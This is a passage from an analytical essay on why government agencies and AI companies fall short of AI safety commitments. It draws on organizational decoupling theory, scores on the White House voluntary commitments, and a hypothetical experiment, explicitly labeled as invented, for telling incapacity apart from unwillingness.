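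More recently, several agencies missed the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI safeguards, although they had known for two years roughly what would be required. An OMB memo first required similar practices in March 2024, under President Biden, with a deadline that December. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025, but kept much of the substance and gave agencies another year.

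Policy reversal can explain part of this. For about ten weeks in early 2025, officials knew that the old policy was under review and had no replacement, so it would have been sensible to wait before starting expensive work. But the reversal doesn't explain the following 12 months. It also doesn't explain why agencies that should have finished most of the work by December 2024 had so little to carry over, unless they had relied on extensions or on paperwork that didn't meet the new requirements.

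Replacing safeguards may also affect implementation less directly. An official who has seen one set replaced might reasonably do the minimum on the next, even if the memo requires more. Interviews could reveal this, but only if the official admitted to slowing down on purpose.

### Compliance on paper

Organization theorists explain the gap between policy and practice differently, as normal and even useful to the organization. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many of their offices and procedures because society expects a respectable organization to have them. Because following those procedures closely might interfere with the real work, organizations keep the procedures separate from the work and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. A school might carefully check that its teachers hold the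 right certificates but rarely watch them teach.

Policy and practice can decouple without anyone intending it. Managers may honestly assume that staff are following the policy, while staff may honestly assume that it was never meant to change what they do.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in "From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk" (2012). In *policy-practice decoupling*, an organization has a policy but doesn't follow it. Most nominal compliance is of this kind, such as a council that exists in a memo but doesn't meet. In *means-ends decoupling*, an organization follows its policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. For example, a New York employer might publish its bias audit on time every year, but the audit's median scores might reveal little about whom the employer interviews.

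Bromley and Powell argued that the second form becomes more common as outsiders monitor organizations more closely. If so, better checking of AI commitments should lead to fuller records and more completed tests, without an equal improvement in how systems perform. The DHS inventory's answers did become more complete under scrutiny, as this argument predicts, but DHS hasn't published the error rates needed to test whether its systems improved.

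Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. In "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992), she argued that when a law doesn't define compliance, organizations create offices and written policies that look like compliance. She later found that judges had come to treat these offices and policies as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, which meant that organizations had helped decide what the law required of them.

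AI rules leave organizations plenty of room to interpret their own obligations. OMB lets agencies decide when an output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex with its own reading of an ambiguous sentence it had written. California's SB 53 gives companies even more control than the employers Edelman studied had, because it makes each company's own framework a legal duty.

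But her theory doesn't fit every case. If agencies were steadily weakening the high-impact category, OPM would have had no reason to complain in 2026 that they were applying it too cautiously to hiring tools. OPM also accepted only part of DHS's argument about human review. It would take several years of OMB guidance and court decisions to see whose interpretation wins.

Some chief AI officers worried about paper compliance. From their interviews, Wang and colleagues concluded that tight reporting deadlines risked creating "compliance theater", in which agencies formally follow the rules but neglect the purpose of the job. The officers know the work well, but the interviews don't establish how often this happens.

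### Rich companies with low scores

The White House voluntary commitments are a useful test of the resource explanation because the signatories include some of the world's richest companies. Apple and Nvidia, each worth trillions of dollars at the end of 2024, scored 13% and 50% in Wang and colleagues' assessment, while Anthropic, a much smaller company, scored 80%. Apple, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Adobe and Salesforce all scored zero on protecting model weights, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

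These companies have the resources to publish a paragraph about their security. Since the scores depend on disclosure, the zeros must come mostly from a decision not to publish, a lack of interest, or having nothing to report. Apple also signed much later than the others, and protecting model weights matters less to some of these companies than to Anthropic.

The higher scores of Frontier Model Forum members and early signatories could reflect peer pressure, or that companies already working on safety were more likely to join and to sign early. The two groups are almost identical, since all six Forum members signed in July 2023 and Inflection was the only other company that did.

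Inflection scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed two months later. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, but Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

Companies that had been in the Forum longer scored higher, as we would expect if peer pressure worked. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 and scored between 73% and 83%, while Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and scored 67%. But Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence, and both were already well ahead of every company outside the Forum. They are unlikely to have done most of that work in seven months, so selection probably explains more of the gap between members and non-members than peer pressure does. Scoring both companies on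 what they had published by April 2024 would largely settle the question.

### Telling "can't" from "won't"

An agency that can't test its AI and one that doesn't want to will often leave the same records, because both will fill in the form, which takes little effort, and skip the test. To tell them apart, a checker has to look for behavior that would be expected from only one of them.

| What to look at | If the organization can't comply | If it doesn't want to |
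|---|---|---|
| Cheap tasks | It does them | It skips the ones that would reveal something unwelcome |
| Work already done | It publishes what it has | It withholds or deletes it |
| Offers of help | It accepts, and results improve | It declines, or nothing changes |
| Notice of an inspection | Little changes without more staff | The work suddenly gets done |

Several cases look like unwillingness by this standard. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. Customs and Border Protection removed its answers about safeguards for its traveler identity app, which a staff shortage can't explain because leaving them up would have been less work. The agency chose to tell the public less, even if, as it might argue, reclassifying the app meant that the answers were no longer required and the deletion was lawful.

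Other cases look more like incapacity. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble learning from other services while the Defense Department's council wasn't meeting. They were looking for help, so they probably weren't trying to avoid the work. Any unwillingness was higher up, among the officials who let the council lapse. Because willingness can differ between levels of the same agency, a checker should ask whose decision stopped the work.

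An experiment could separate the two causes more reliably. Suppose OMB finds 80 high-impact systems that haven't been properly tested and randomly divides them into four groups of 20. It lends engineers to the teams behind one group, tells the teams behind another that inspectors will rerun their tests in six months, does both for a third, and leaves the fourth alone. The table shows three invented results.

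| Systems properly tested after six months, of 20 | Neither | Engineers only | Inspection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams lacked capacity | 4 | 15 | 5 | 16 |
| Teams lacked motivation | 4 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Teams lacked both | 4 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

In the last row, either remedy would appear to fail on its own, so an evaluator who tried only one might wrongly conclude it was useless. The inspectors would have to examine the tests themselves in all four groups, because otherwise a team that wanted only to look compliant could pass by filling in the form. If the same engineers work on several systems, OMB would also have to assign whole agencies to a group, and with only a few dozen agencies the results would be much less precise.
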